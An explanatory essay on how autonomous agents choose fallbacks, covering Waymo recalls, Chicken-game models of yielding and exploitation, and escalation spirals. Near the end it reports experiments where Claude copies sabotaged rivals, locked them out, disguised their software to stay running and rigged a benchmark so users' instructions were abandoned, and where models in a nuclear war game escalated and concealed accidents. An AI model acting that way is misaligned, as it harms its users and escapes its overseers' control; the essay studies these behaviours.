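According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they occasionally sent a request for a human to confirm that it was safe to go. So many requests arrived at once that a backlog built up, and cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion. Waymo eventually suspended the service, had its cars pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves.

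Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. But they can fail suddenly when requests arrive faster than operators can answer them. Suppose 40 operators each take half a minute to answer a request, so that they clear 80 a minute. At 70 requests a minute, cars hardly wait. At 100, the queue grows by 20 every minute, and after ten minutes a car that asks for help waits two and a half minutes. To fix this, Waymo gave its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively", which moved the default some way from waiting towards going.

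### Robotaxis that drove on

On 6 November 2026 the California Highway Patrol used a traffic break to clear debris from Interstate 280 in San Francisco. In a traffic break, patrol cars with flashing lights weave slowly across all the lanes to hold back the vehicles behind them. A Waymo car came up to the waiting traffic and tried to get past. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* describes it edging towards an opening and hesitating before a patrol car swerved across to close the gap. The robotaxi then rejoined the queue. The officers had no contact with Waymo before or after.

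In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan remembers being confused by a first traffic break too, but still slowing down and staying behind the police. This is clearly the better choice for a driver who can't tell what the patrol cars are doing, because waiting delays the driver by a few minutes, while passing could put the car among people working on a road they believe is empty.

The day before, three Waymo cars had driven into a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned the company's driverless cars from all state freeways starting 11 November, calling the cars an "imminent hazard". The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Waymo also took its cars off freeways in its other markets but kept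 them running on city streets.

On 19 November, Waymo issued two recalls, one over closed freeway lanes and the other over junctions where a person directs traffic. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the freeway recall covered all 4,488 cars and followed eleven incidents between 1 October and 9 November, none involving collisions or injuries. At the end of November, the company still had no permanent fix and was keeping the cars off freeways. On the other recall, Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes a collision involving a car that had followed an officer's directions until something briefly hid the officer from view. Waymo had already updated the software by 6 November.

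Waymo puts the cars' rate of serious crashes 95% below that of human drivers, so these incidents do not show that the cars are generally reckless. They matter here because several came from precautions that worked against each other.

The clearest example involves school buses, which drivers in the United States must not pass while the red lights are flashing. Waymo had programmed its cars not to obstruct buses. In August 2025 it changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that some cars then stopped correctly for a school bus, wrongly calculated that they were in its way, and drove past. The cars received 12 citations but hit nobody. Waymo updated all 3,067 cars that November. A year later NHTSA was asking whether the update had worked, because most of the known violations came after it.

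In a similar case at roadworks on 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars drove between cones into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo said in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much weight to avoiding other hazards. Waymo changed the software's priorities and returned to freeways on 25 June, but new incidents began in October.

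A compromise between stopping and going can be worse than either. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that in April 2026 one of its empty cars, on a 40 mph road, detected water that might be too deep to cross. The car slowed down but still drove in, and the water was too deep.

### Four questions to ask about a fallback

The designer should first ask whether the agent can undo the fallback. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian, who landed in the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then moved again and dragged her 20 feet. Cruise later explained that the software had mistaken the crash for a side impact and was pulling over to get out of traffic. Pulling over is normally a better fallback than stopping in the lane, but after a collision staying still is easier to undo, because the car can still move once someone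 has checked underneath it.

Who bears the burden of the fallback also matters. If a stalled robotaxi holds up 30 cars for ten minutes, their drivers lose five hours in total, while its own passenger loses ten minutes. A company that counts only losses to its own passengers and cars will make stopping look almost harmless. The cost of yielding, like the clash cost C, should include everyone's losses.

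The designer should then ask whether the fallback stays safe when many agents use it at once. In a fleet of 1,000 cars, if each car stalls independently about once in 1,000 hours, the city has to deal with roughly one stalled car an hour. If a common cause instead stalls all 1,000 cars in the same hour once every 1,000 hours, the average is the same, but traffic across the city comes to a halt. Tests on a single car can't distinguish these two cases. Cars with the same software are likely to respond in the same way to the same power cut, so the designer has to test them together.

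The last question is who ends the fallback, and on what evidence. The cars at the school buses ended their own stops because they wrongly predicted what the bus driver wanted. An agent that can end its own fallback should wait for a positive sign, such as the bus's lights going off. Losing sight of the officer who gave an order isn't a sign that the order has expired. Other people may also need to end the stop. California law now gives emergency officials a way to move a stalled car, and under the 2026 rules they can close off an area electronically. Companies then have two minutes to direct their cars out of it, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*.

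| Fallback | Can the agent undo it? | Who bears the cost? | What if many do it? | Who ends it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop in the lane | Yes, unless another vehicle hits it first | Traffic and emergency vehicles behind | Gridlock | A remote operator or someone at the scene |
| Pull over and park | Usually, but not if someone is under the car | Mostly the passenger | Kerb space runs out | The car or its operator |
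| Slow down and continue | Not once it is in deep water or among road workers | Passengers and people ahead | More cars enter the same danger | The car |
| Keep off freeways | Yes | Passengers, through longer trips | More traffic on city streets | The company, with the regulator's consent in California |

### A software agent that stops halfway

Suppose the buying agent has agreed a price for the 500 chairs and cancelled a backup order with another supplier. It is about to pay when the seller sends new bank details. The agent can't tell whether this is a routine change or fraud. Stopping can do harm even though no money moves, because the agent's principal now has no chairs and no backup, and the seller is holding stock for a buyer that has gone silent.

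Pausing the payment is still right, because a bank transfer is hard to recover and a delay usually does little harm. The agent's mistake was to cancel the backup order before paying. Steps that are hard to undo should come last. Within a single database, software can group steps into a transaction, so that either all of them take effect or none do. No such mechanism covers two companies and a bank, so for each step the designer has to specify a second step that reverses it or limits the damage, such as placing the backup order again.

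The agent should tell the seller that the payment is on hold, since the seller bears part of the cost. It should also refer the new details to a named person, who can check them by calling a number already on file. If a large supplier changes banks, every purchasing agent in the company may refer the same question to the same clerk on the same morning, much as Waymo's cars did at the dark junctions. The clerk needs a way to answer once for all of them. The pause also needs a deadline and a default action if nobody replies by then. Here the payment should stay blocked, because releasing it would give a fraudster a reason to wait, and the agent should try to restore the backup order.

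## How agents that always yield are exploited

Suppose a car's designers find before release that 5% of pedestrians keep going when a car approaches. Because a collision would be so bad, they make the car yield every time. A year later, people on its routes have noticed, and p, the share who keep going, has risen to 60%. The designers redo the calculation and find that the case for yielding is even stronger, as it always is in Chicken when p rises. An agent that considers each encounter separately will therefore never find a reason to stop yielding, however many people push in front of it. The designers will see the problem only if they treat the default as a policy and ask how counterparts respond to it.

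### The counterpart's side of the table

Once others have learned an agent's default, it works as a commitment, and the break-even calculation for Chicken applies to the counterpart too. Let C now be the counterpart's loss in a clash. If the counterpart knows that the agent holds firm with probability h, it does better by pushing in when h is below 1/C. For an agent that always yields, h is zero, so every counterpart does better by pushing in, however large its loss in a clash would be. The agent's exploitability is the amount it loses to a counterpart who has learned its policy, here 1 per meeting, and testers can use this as a score.

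A very small chance that the car won't yield would change this. With C at 1,000, a pedestrian who knows the policy will wait if h is just above 0.1%. But some pedestrians won't notice the threat, such as young children and people looking at their phones. If they make up 5% of pedestrians, about 5 encounters in 100,000 will end in a collision. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each with 20 such encounters a day, would hit somebody about once a day.

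A serious injury is far worse than a thousand short delays. If C is a million, h only has to exceed one in a million, and the same fleet would hit somebody about once every 1,000 days. The expected harm is still 0.05 per encounter, because the threat must always be bad enough to outweigh the gain from pushing in, and 5% of people are not deterred by it.

People would also struggle to learn of such a threat from experience. Someone who steps in front of 500 cars, each with a 0.1% chance of not stopping, has a 61% chance of seeing them all stop. So a manufacturer would have to publicise the policy for it to work, and it is hard to imagine one doing so.

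### A street where every car stops

*Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016) applies the game of Chicken to crosswalks. Millard-Ball points out that pedestrians today usually give way to cars, even where they have priority, because the driver might be drunk or distracted. The risk of a careless driver makes h positive without anyone designing it. A driverless car won't be drunk and will follow the law, so a pedestrian can cross "with impunity" as long as the car has room to brake. Cyclists can ride in the middle of the lane for the same reason, and driverless cars might cut in front of one another.

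*Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (Michieli and Badia, 2018) assigns illustrative payoffs to a similar encounter. A cyclist gets 20 for riding over a crossing in front of a vehicle that stops, and −500 if the vehicle doesn't stop. Waiting is worth 6 or 8 when a person is driving. If a human driver fails to stop 2.7% of the time, riding and waiting are equally good for the cyclist, who in equilibrium waits in 94% of encounters. A driverless car does better by stopping whatever the cyclist does, and because the cyclist knows this, the cyclist always rides.

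Across a million simulated crossings in the same model, the cautious default also made collisions rarer as the share of driverless cars rose. People took more liberties with these cars, but the cars always stopped for them.

Whether pedestrians who stop giving way to self-driving cars are exploiting them depends on whose interests we include. In UC Santa Cruz's *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars*, Millard-Ball compares the passenger's experience to driving along a street full of "unaccompanied five-year-old children". But he also thinks the change could encourage neighbourhoods built around walking. Planners could respond with fences and stricter enforcement against jaywalking, or give pedestrians more of the street and move drop-offs to the edge of busy districts. At a marked crosswalk, pedestrians who stop giving way are only taking the priority the law already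 gives them.

The Chicken table supports this more generous reading. When the car yields and the pedestrian goes, the car loses 1 and the pedestrian gains 1, so the total is zero. The threat described above, with C at 1,000 for both sides, lowers the total to −0.1 per encounter, because occasional clashes hurt both sides with no offsetting gain. A city that gives equal weight to the pedestrian and the passenger therefore has no reason to want the threat, unless yielding causes a larger loss than the pedestrian's gain, for instance because a bus full of people is waiting behind the car.

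### The freezing robot problem

Roboticists use the term "freezing robot problem" for a machine so cautious that it stops making progress among people. In *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust*, Camara and Fox (2022) argue that a car that yields to everyone could come to a complete halt in a crowded area once pedestrians understand how it behaves.

If a car needs six clear seconds to get past a crossing point, and pedestrians arrive at random and never wait for it, its delay grows much faster than the number of pedestrians.

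| Average time between pedestrians | Car's average wait |
|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 0.6 seconds |
| 6 seconds | 4 seconds |
| 2 seconds | 32 seconds |
| 1 second | 6 minutes 36 seconds |

A default that causes almost no delay in a suburb can therefore fail completely outside a railway station, and a trial on quiet streets won't reveal the problem. The calculation leaves out pedestrians who wave the car through. Even a few of them would help a good deal, if the people behind them also waited.

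Some field evidence suggests that people learn to push in front of vehicles that always yield. *Empirical game theory of pedestrian interaction for autonomous vehicles* (Camara, Romano and colleagues, 2018) describes automated minibuses that ran for several weeks in La Rochelle, France, and Trikala, Greece. Once local people learned that the minibuses stopped for any obstacle, pedestrians and drivers regularly pushed in front of them. Some pedestrians did it for fun while the passengers were trying to get to work. The account draws on research that Madigan, Nordhoff and colleagues (2019) later published as an analysis of 22 hours of video. Camara and colleagues do not report how often people pushed in, so it is hard to tell how much of the minibuses' delay came from people taking advantage.

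*Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026) cites a field experiment in which drivers accepted smaller gaps and followed more closely around a driverless car. The experimenters attributed this to drivers exploiting the car's defensive driving. Two other studies found that people follow driverless cars more closely than other cars. The smaller gaps are stronger evidence of exploitation than the close following, because a driver who pulls into a small gap is relying on the other car to make room, while one who tailgates a cautious car may just be impatient.

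This has not been fully tested, because no city yet has mostly driverless cars and pedestrians who have had years to get used to them. Waymo's robotaxis still run in San Francisco, so pedestrians have not brought them to a complete standstill there. But most of the cars around them have human drivers, and a pedestrian who steps out without looking can't be sure the approaching car is a robotaxi.

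### How people treat cooperative machines

People may gain by taking advantage of an agent that always yields, but they often pass up small gains at a stranger's expense. If they showed machines the same restraint, a yielding default would be safer than the theory implies. *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) tested this in nine online experiments. Each participant played one game, once, for small sums of money, and knew whether the other player was a person or an AI. The AI cooperated as often as people did.

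In this version of Chicken, two players who both yield get 70 points each. If only one yields, that player gets 20 and the other gets 100. If neither yields, both get nothing. In the Trust game, the first player can end the game with 30 points each or leave the decision to the second player, who then chooses between 70 each and keeping 100 while the first player gets nothing. In Reciprocity, a new game, a player decides whether to repay a partner who has just taken a risk without any prospect of extra gain.

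| Share of people who cooperated | With a person | With an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, second player | 75% | 34% |
| Reciprocity, final decision | 43% | 22% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% |
| Stag Hunt | 86% | 80% |

Distrust does not explain the difference. In Chicken, 67% of participants expected a human partner to yield, and 70% expected an AI partner to yield. Among those who expected their partner to yield, 73% yielded to a person but only 57% yielded to an AI.

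Since partners yielded 69% of the time, holding firm earned 69 points on average and yielding earned 54.5. Most people who faced another person yielded anyway, giving up 14.5 points on average. Something other than money kept them from exploiting a partner who was likely to yield, and it restrained people less when the partner was a machine. Guilt may be part of the reason, since participants who exploited a kind partner in Reciprocity felt much less guilty when the partner was an AI.

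In the Stag Hunt, a player who betrays a trusting partner gets 50 points instead of 100. People did not turn on the machine when they had nothing to gain, and the difference between 86% and 80% was small enough to be chance. A trusting default therefore looks much less exposed to exploitation in a true Stag Hunt than a yielding default does in Chicken.

These were one-off games for a couple of dollars, so they are weak evidence of how a person would behave in front of a moving car. The Chicken game, which most resembles the crosswalk, also produced one of the weaker results. When Karpus and colleagues repeated it with a different description of the AI, more people cooperated with the AI. They attributed the increase partly to less exploitation and partly to greater caution during the pandemic. The Trust result held up, even when participants knew that the AI earned money for an institution.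 The researchers did not test an AI that earned money for a particular person, which is closer to the case of a robotaxi with a passenger.

The effect also varies by country. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compared how 600 people in Japan and the earlier American participants played Trust and the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Trust, 56% of the Japanese second players cooperated with an AI, against 34% of the Americans. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Japanese cooperation rate was 41% with people and 42% with machines. Japanese participants who exploited an AI rated their guilt at 2.5 on average on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 0.7 among the Americans.

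In Trust, the Japanese players still cooperated somewhat less with an AI than with a person (56% against 66%), but the difference was not statistically significant. Exploitation in Japan may be weak rather than absent, and the study did not include Chicken. Still, a company that measures how people treat its cars in Phoenix shouldn't assume the same figures for Tokyo.

### Sequential Chicken

One proposed remedy is to let the car bargain for space as human drivers do. The one-shot table represents this bargaining poorly, because a driver and a pedestrian adjust to each other all the way to the crossing point. *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Fox, Camara and Markkula, 2018) introduced the Sequential Chicken model, which splits the approach into a series of small games.

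The car and the pedestrian move along two lines of squares that cross. On each turn, both choose a speed without seeing the other's choice. SLOW moves a player one square and FAST moves it two. They cannot steer, signal or stop completely. Going slowly takes more time, but if both are within the last two squares at the same time, both receive a crash penalty. The model measures everything in seconds, so a crash penalty of 100 means a player would accept a delay of up to 100 seconds to avoid a certain crash.

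To solve the game, we start near the crossing point and work backwards. Say both players are three squares away.

| | Pedestrian SLOW | Pedestrian FAST |
|---|---|---|
| **Car SLOW** | Both two squares away, and a crash is now unavoidable | Pedestrian passes first |
| **Car FAST** | Car passes first | Crash |

The players are safe only if they choose different speeds. Neither knows what the other will do, so in the symmetric equilibrium each slows down with a probability of nearly one half. If a crash counts as a loss of 100 seconds, being level at this point is worth about −50 seconds to each player. That value then goes into the tables for earlier positions. For example, two players who are level five squares away will reach this position if both choose FAST. Repeating the calculation gives a value and a best strategy for every pair of positions back to the start.

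Each player has only a small chance of slowing down when far from the crossing point, and the chance rises towards one half as they approach. As soon as one slows and the other doesn't, the faster player goes first. Nearly all encounters end this way. But the chance that neither has yielded never reaches zero, so the best strategies always include some risk of a crash, and a car that removes this risk from its own behaviour must always yield.

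The basic model assumes that a crash is equally bad for both players, which is clearly wrong for a car and a pedestrian. Camara and Fox find that when one player has more to lose, that player yields more often. They note that this could make it rational to buy a heavier vehicle so that others yield, and that a tax might be needed to discourage it. A manufacturer that used the model to save its passengers time would have the same incentive.

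### A real vehicle and 27 pedestrians

Camara and colleagues first tested the model as a board game with eight pairs of players. Later studies used people walking towards each other and people meeting a simulated car in virtual reality. *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) was the first study to test it with a real self-driving vehicle.

The experiment used a small one-person vehicle. Every half second, its software predicted whether the vehicle and the pedestrian would reach the crossing point at about the same time. If so, it picked FAST or SLOW at random, using the model's probabilities for a crash penalty of 100 seconds. Each of 27 people made 20 crossings, knowing that the vehicle would sometimes let them pass and sometimes try to go first.

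The recordings contained 572 moments of conflict, about a tenth of all the data points. The pedestrian eventually went first in 57% of them, and the vehicle went first in the rest. Hardly any pedestrians had yielded when they were four metres from the crossing point, but almost all of those still in conflict with the vehicle had yielded by the time they reached that point. The model closely reproduced this increase in yielding.

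The 57% shouldn't be used to predict who would win on a real street, because the experimenter adjusted the vehicle's starting point after each crossing, moving it closer if the pedestrian had won and further away if the pedestrian had lost. This produced many close contests but also pushed the results towards an even split.

The best fit implied that participants treated a crash as only as bad as losing three seconds. Soni and Fox would have expected something like millions of seconds for a real collision. But the vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second, under half a mile per hour, and participants had to take tiny steps to match its speed, so a collision would hardly have hurt. An operator on board could also stop the vehicle at once by letting go of a handle, and did so three times. All three pedestrians involved said they had been testing the operator and would otherwise have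 been less aggressive.

Soni and Fox suggest that the three seconds may partly reflect discomfort at having the vehicle so close, since the model counts a near miss in the same square as a crash. The experiment can't separate that discomfort from the wish to avoid a crash. Earlier results suggest that the setting matters too. In the walking study, people again treated a crash as equivalent to a delay of about three seconds, but in virtual reality, where the simulated car could hit them, they accepted almost any delay to avoid one. The fitted number seems to depend mostly on how dangerous the encounter feels, so a designer can't apply it to a road.

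The experiment also had no comparison vehicle that always yielded, so it can't show whether the test vehicle's occasional firmness caused people to yield. It does show that people yielded in roughly the pattern the model predicts, at least at very low speeds. To test the cause, researchers would need to run the same crossings with a vehicle that always yielded and see whether people learned to ignore it.

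### Deterrence without injury

Camara and Fox take seriously the objection that nobody should be allowed to build a car that deliberately keeps a chance of hitting people. Engineers have a professional duty to make their systems safe for the public, and if a car killed someone because its programmers had chosen not to make it always stop, a court might treat the death as premeditated. The objection is even stronger because people who understand the threat step back, so the car would hit only those the threat could never have deterred, such as small children and people who didn't see the car.

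A company that programmed thousands of cars to impose such a risk would be choosing it. Defenders could reply that human drivers already impose the same risk, but they do so through failings that society tries to reduce. The objection seems decisive against any policy that carries a real chance of injury.

Deterrence depends only on the average loss from pushing in, so small, frequent penalties can replace a rare, terrible one. If pushing in gains a pedestrian 1, the car can remove the gain with a 0.1% chance of a loss of 1,000, or with a loss of just over 1 every time. For example, if stepping out first saves four seconds, a car can always stop but roll up slowly enough that the pedestrian hesitates for five seconds before crossing. Pushing in then no longer saves time. The 5% of pedestrians who don't notice the car lose a few seconds at worst. The passenger also loses time, but only when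 somebody pushes in.

Camara and Fox prefer that the vehicle deter people by coming close to them. People feel uncomfortable when something enters their personal space, which extends to about 1.2 metres, and this discomfort could make them less willing to push in. But with the response time and braking used for the safe gaps in the previous section, a car that must be able to stop within 1.2 metres can't approach faster than about 1 metre per second, which is slower than most people walk. Closeness might suit a delivery robot in a shopping street, but at 30 mph a near miss is dangerous, and even at low speed a frightened person may stumble.

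Other suggestions include sounding the horn, spraying water and showing offenders on a screen. Camara and Fox admit that the legal status of deliberately inflicting even small harms on the public is unclear. Fines are at least a familiar kind of penalty. When Michieli and Badia changed their game to fine cyclists 15 for crossing out of turn, the cyclist waited while the car went. But they also made waiting more valuable to the cyclist. With the original payoffs, a fine of 15 would reduce the value of riding in front of a stopped car from 20 to 5, while waiting beside one is worth 3, so the fine would have to be more than 17 to make the cyclist wait.

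The buying agent can find a harmless threat much more easily, because it can walk away. Suppose the seller would accept $70 a chair and knows that the buyer will pay any price below $100 if pressed. The seller then makes $25 a chair above its minimum every time it insists on $95, compared with $5 if it accepts $75. To make the seller accept $75, the buyer has to be ready to refuse $95 more than 80% of the time. The buyer must be far firmer than the car had to be, since a lost sale costs the seller only the $5 a chair it would have made at $75, and language-model agents that concede too readily will fall well short. Refusing injures nobody, but if the seller really can't go below $95, both principals lose a deal they would have wanted.

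## How holding firm leads to escalation

An agent that keeps losing to pushy counterparts can hold firm more often, which helps if they back down. But a counterpart that feels threatened may respond more forcefully, and the agent may then respond more forcefully still. This escalation can begin even when neither side intended to harm the other.

### The security dilemma

Suppose two software agents share a folder. The first finds that some of its files are missing, so it restricts access to the folder. The second, which had deleted the files by mistake, can no longer do its own job and overrides the restriction. The first now thinks the deletion was deliberate and blocks the second from the whole system. Each agent was only protecting its work, but its actions looked to the other like proof of hostility.

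*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978), an article on international politics, defines a security dilemma as a situation where the steps a state takes for its own safety make other states less safe. Some protective measures don't have this effect. Bars on a house's windows, for example, threaten only burglars. But Britain before the First World War needed a navy strong enough to protect its shipping, and the same ships could cut off Germany's trade and isolate its colonies. When Germany began building a powerful fleet, Britain objected that it could only be an offensive weapon. Jervis agrees that the fleet was aimed at Britain, but adds that the British often overlooked the threat their own navy posed to Germany.

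Jervis also quotes a British army memo of 1903 about building a railway near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author compared what would happen if only Britain built one, if only Russia did, or if both did, and favoured building. The memo left out the possibility that neither country would build.

Jervis writes in *Deterrence and Perception* that leaders usually think their own intentions are clear, especially when those intentions are peaceful, so they rarely ask how their actions look to the other side. A software agent can make the same mistake when it weighs evidence. Say the first agent in the shared folder starts with a 5% suspicion that the other is hostile, and expects a hostile agent to override the restriction 90% of the time. If it forgets that its own restriction provoked the override, and assumes that an innocent agent would do this only 1% of the time, its suspicion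 rises to 83%. But an innocent agent that can't do its job might well override the restriction 60% of the time, and on that assumption the suspicion rises only to 7%.

### The spiral model and the deterrence model

A handout from MIT OpenCourseWare compares two explanations of war from Jervis's 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*. In both, a state adopts a policy because it wrongly expects the other side to comply. In the spiral model, it threatens a state that is acting out of fear, and that state becomes more afraid and resists. In the deterrence model, it makes concessions to a state that wants to expand, and that state sees them as weakness and demands more.

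| | Counterpart is afraid | Counterpart is looking for weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent yields** | Tension falls | Counterpart demands more |
| **Agent holds firm** | Counterpart takes a stronger step | Counterpart backs down |

A frightened counterpart answers firmness with firmness. It may open with the same hostile-looking step as one that is not frightened, so the agent may not be able to tell from that step which kind it faces.

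The two models can also apply to the same conflict. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe a state that holds its rivals in contempt and bullies them because it expects no firm response. Earlier concessions can encourage this contempt. A spiral may then begin when the rivals do respond. The notes add that their response may also correct the bully's mistake and slow the spiral.

Those notes reserve the term "spiral model" for conflicts driven by misperception. *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, an article about Jervis's work, instead describes the security dilemma as the model's rational foundation. The difference matters to a designer because better information should stop spirals if they come from mistakes, but an agent with good reason to be afraid also needs protection, preferably without threatening anyone else.

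### Why the size of the reply matters

A conflict grows or dies out depending on how large each reply is compared with the step it answers. If every reply is r times the previous step, the nth reply is rⁿ times the first step.

| Size of each reply | After 5 replies | After 10 replies | After 20 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 times the last step | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Equal to the last step | 1 | 1 | 1 |
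| 1.2 times the last step | 2.5 | 6.2 | 38 |

If each reply is 1.2 times as severe as the one before, the conflict grows sixfold in ten replies, while at 0.8 times it shrinks to about a tenth. Two programs that reply every ten seconds would exchange ten replies in under two minutes, before most human supervisors noticed.

When the two sides use different ratios, the conflict grows if the product of the ratios is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. If the counterpart replies at 1.2 and the agent at 0.8, each pair of replies multiplies the conflict by 0.96, so it slowly shrinks. An agent that always replies at 0.8 can end a spiral by itself, as long as the counterpart's ratio stays below 1.25.

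Agents may escalate without meaning to because they have to estimate how much harm the last step did. An agent that tries to match each step exactly but overestimates the harm by 20% does 20% more harm than it suffered. If both sides do this, the harm done by each reply grows about sixfold over ten replies, while each side believes it is only matching the other. To allow for errors of that size, an agent has to aim to do less than 83% of the harm it thinks it has suffered.

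Accidents create a similar problem. Suppose mistakes add one unit of harm to every reply. If each side otherwise returns 80% of the harm it last received, the harm per reply levels off at five units. If each side returns all of it, the harm grows by one unit with every reply.

### Three agents with incompatible instructions

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which software agents escalated without any hostile intent at the start. The company based the experiment on behaviour it had seen in real use. Researchers gave three copies of the same Claude model access to a shared computer and told each to rewrite the same server program in a different programming language. At first, no copy knew that the others existed. The researchers watched each group for four hours and repeated the experiment 120 times with every model they tested.

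All the models quickly assumed, wrongly at first, that the others were deliberately obstructing them. They began to sabotage one another while protecting their own work, which soon made the assumption true. Some locked the others out of their accounts, some ran programs that kept shutting down their rivals' work, and some disguised their own software to keep it running.

The researchers sorted the endings into four groups. In some episodes one copy won by force, usually by taking away the others' access. In others, all but one copy gave up and refused to escalate further, which the researchers called passivity. A third group ended in a truce that every copy accepted, and the rest had no settlement after four hours.

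With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most ended by force or never reached a settlement. Most episodes with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models ended within two hours.

In many of the truces, the copies worked out that the others were following conflicting instructions. They apologised, removed their harmful code and asked for a human to step in. One copy of Opus 4.8 wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" while it had "behaved badly".

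Mythos 5 still got into conflicts despite the 98%. In some episodes with Mythos 5 and the earlier Mythos Preview, one copy first won by force, then reversed the lockout and agreed to a truce. Anthropic notes that more capable models can also take forceful action more quickly.

A truce can also fail the people who gave the instructions. In several episodes, the copies of Mythos 5 held a contest for the best-performing version of the program. The copy working in the language Rust looked for performance measures that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust. The losing copies then abandoned their users' instructions. Calling in a human was the better outcome, because only the people who gave the conflicting instructions could say which one should be followed.

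Anthropic suspects that two things help agents settle: considering how the others see the situation and will react, and knowing when to stop acting alone. The experiment didn't test either explanation directly. It also had no version in which the copies knew about one another from the start, so it can't show how much of the fighting that knowledge would have prevented. The agents in each episode were copies of one model, which tend to reason alike, so they may have agreed more easily than agents from different companies would.

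### Simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, both players announced what they intended to do and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the one they had announced. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

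At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. Eight of the 30 available actions involved some concession, the mildest being a symbolic gesture of restraint, and no model chose any of the eight. The most accommodating action any model chose was to return all forces to their original positions, which made up about 7% of actions taken. When models de-escalated, they reduced the level of violence without offering a concession.

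The simulation also produced accidents. Whenever a player chose a nuclear-level action, even just announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons, the simulation had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with an action up to three steps higher. Only that player learned that the change was an accident. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. Although the prompts suggested that players consider revealing accidents, no player ever told an opponent about one. The opponents read the accidents as deliberate aggression.

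An admission alone would have been weak evidence of an accident, since an aggressor could make the same claim. But a player could have backed it up by reversing the step on the next turn, which an aggressor would be less willing to do.

Threats rarely worked, with opponents de-escalating after 27% of the 285 threats of the form "if you do this, we will do that". They de-escalated after 25% of nuclear-level actions. Payne concludes that threats provoked escalation more often than compliance. That goes a little beyond these figures, which group opponents that stayed at the same level with those that escalated, and don't show how often opponents de-escalated when nobody had threatened them. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the threats and often didn't carry them out, though Claude's 34 threats worked hardly any better.

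The rules may explain why nobody made concessions. On each turn, territory shifted towards the player who had taken the stronger action, and the shift grew with the gap between the two actions. A player five points ahead won outright. A player who conceded while the other pressed on therefore always lost territory, and if both conceded equally, neither gained any.

The scenarios also discouraged backing down. In one, the player was told that backing down would make its allies defect. In another, it was told that the side that hesitated would face "total annihilation" and that success required decisive nuclear action. None described anything a leader might gain from compromise.

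Payne considers the objection that the Cold War setting steered the models, and replies that they behaved very differently in the same scenarios. This is a good answer for the differences, but all three models refused to concede, as we would expect if the refusal came from the rules. The games show that these models will escalate a long way when the rules reward it, but they provide much less evidence about what the models would do if a concession could leave both sides better off.

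### Other tests of language models

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) removed the scoring rule. They asked eight models to recommend an action in 151 scenarios written by specialists in international relations. Several of the models were newer than those in Payne's games. The 76 scenarios about escalation offered five options: no escalation, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. The models answered every version of every question five times, giving about 380,000 responses.

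In the escalation scenarios, models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of answers, and every model recommended actual use less than 2% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose no escalation in 58% of answers, the highest share of any model. These models look far more restrained than Payne's, which supports the view that the rules of his game affected the results. But the two tests also differ in other ways. For example, the benchmark has no opponent to respond, so a spiral can't develop.

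The answers were also inconsistent. All five agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts, and for 24% a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Much as with Payne's accidents, a counterpart would occasionally see the agent take a far larger step than its past behaviour had suggested.

The language a model reasons in can change its choice. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, gave nine models a single decision in a fictional contest between two nations. Each model advised the only nation with nuclear weapons, and launching them guaranteed victory with no risk of retaliation. In one version that nation was about to win anyway, so the strike was pointless. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still launched in 12 of 30 runs in English, but in none of 30 runs in Japanese.

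To find out why, Touchent kept the English prompt and told the model which language to reason in. It launched 93% of the time when told to reason in English and 37% when told to reason in Japanese. When reasoning in Japanese, it often brought up moral costs and the loss of life, which were not in the prompt. Telling the model to write out its analysis in English had raised the launch rate from 40% to 93%, so asking an agent to think harder doesn't necessarily make it more careful. Five of the nine models showed no language effect and launched in most runs, as might be expected given that the prompt instructed them to win and didn't mention victims.

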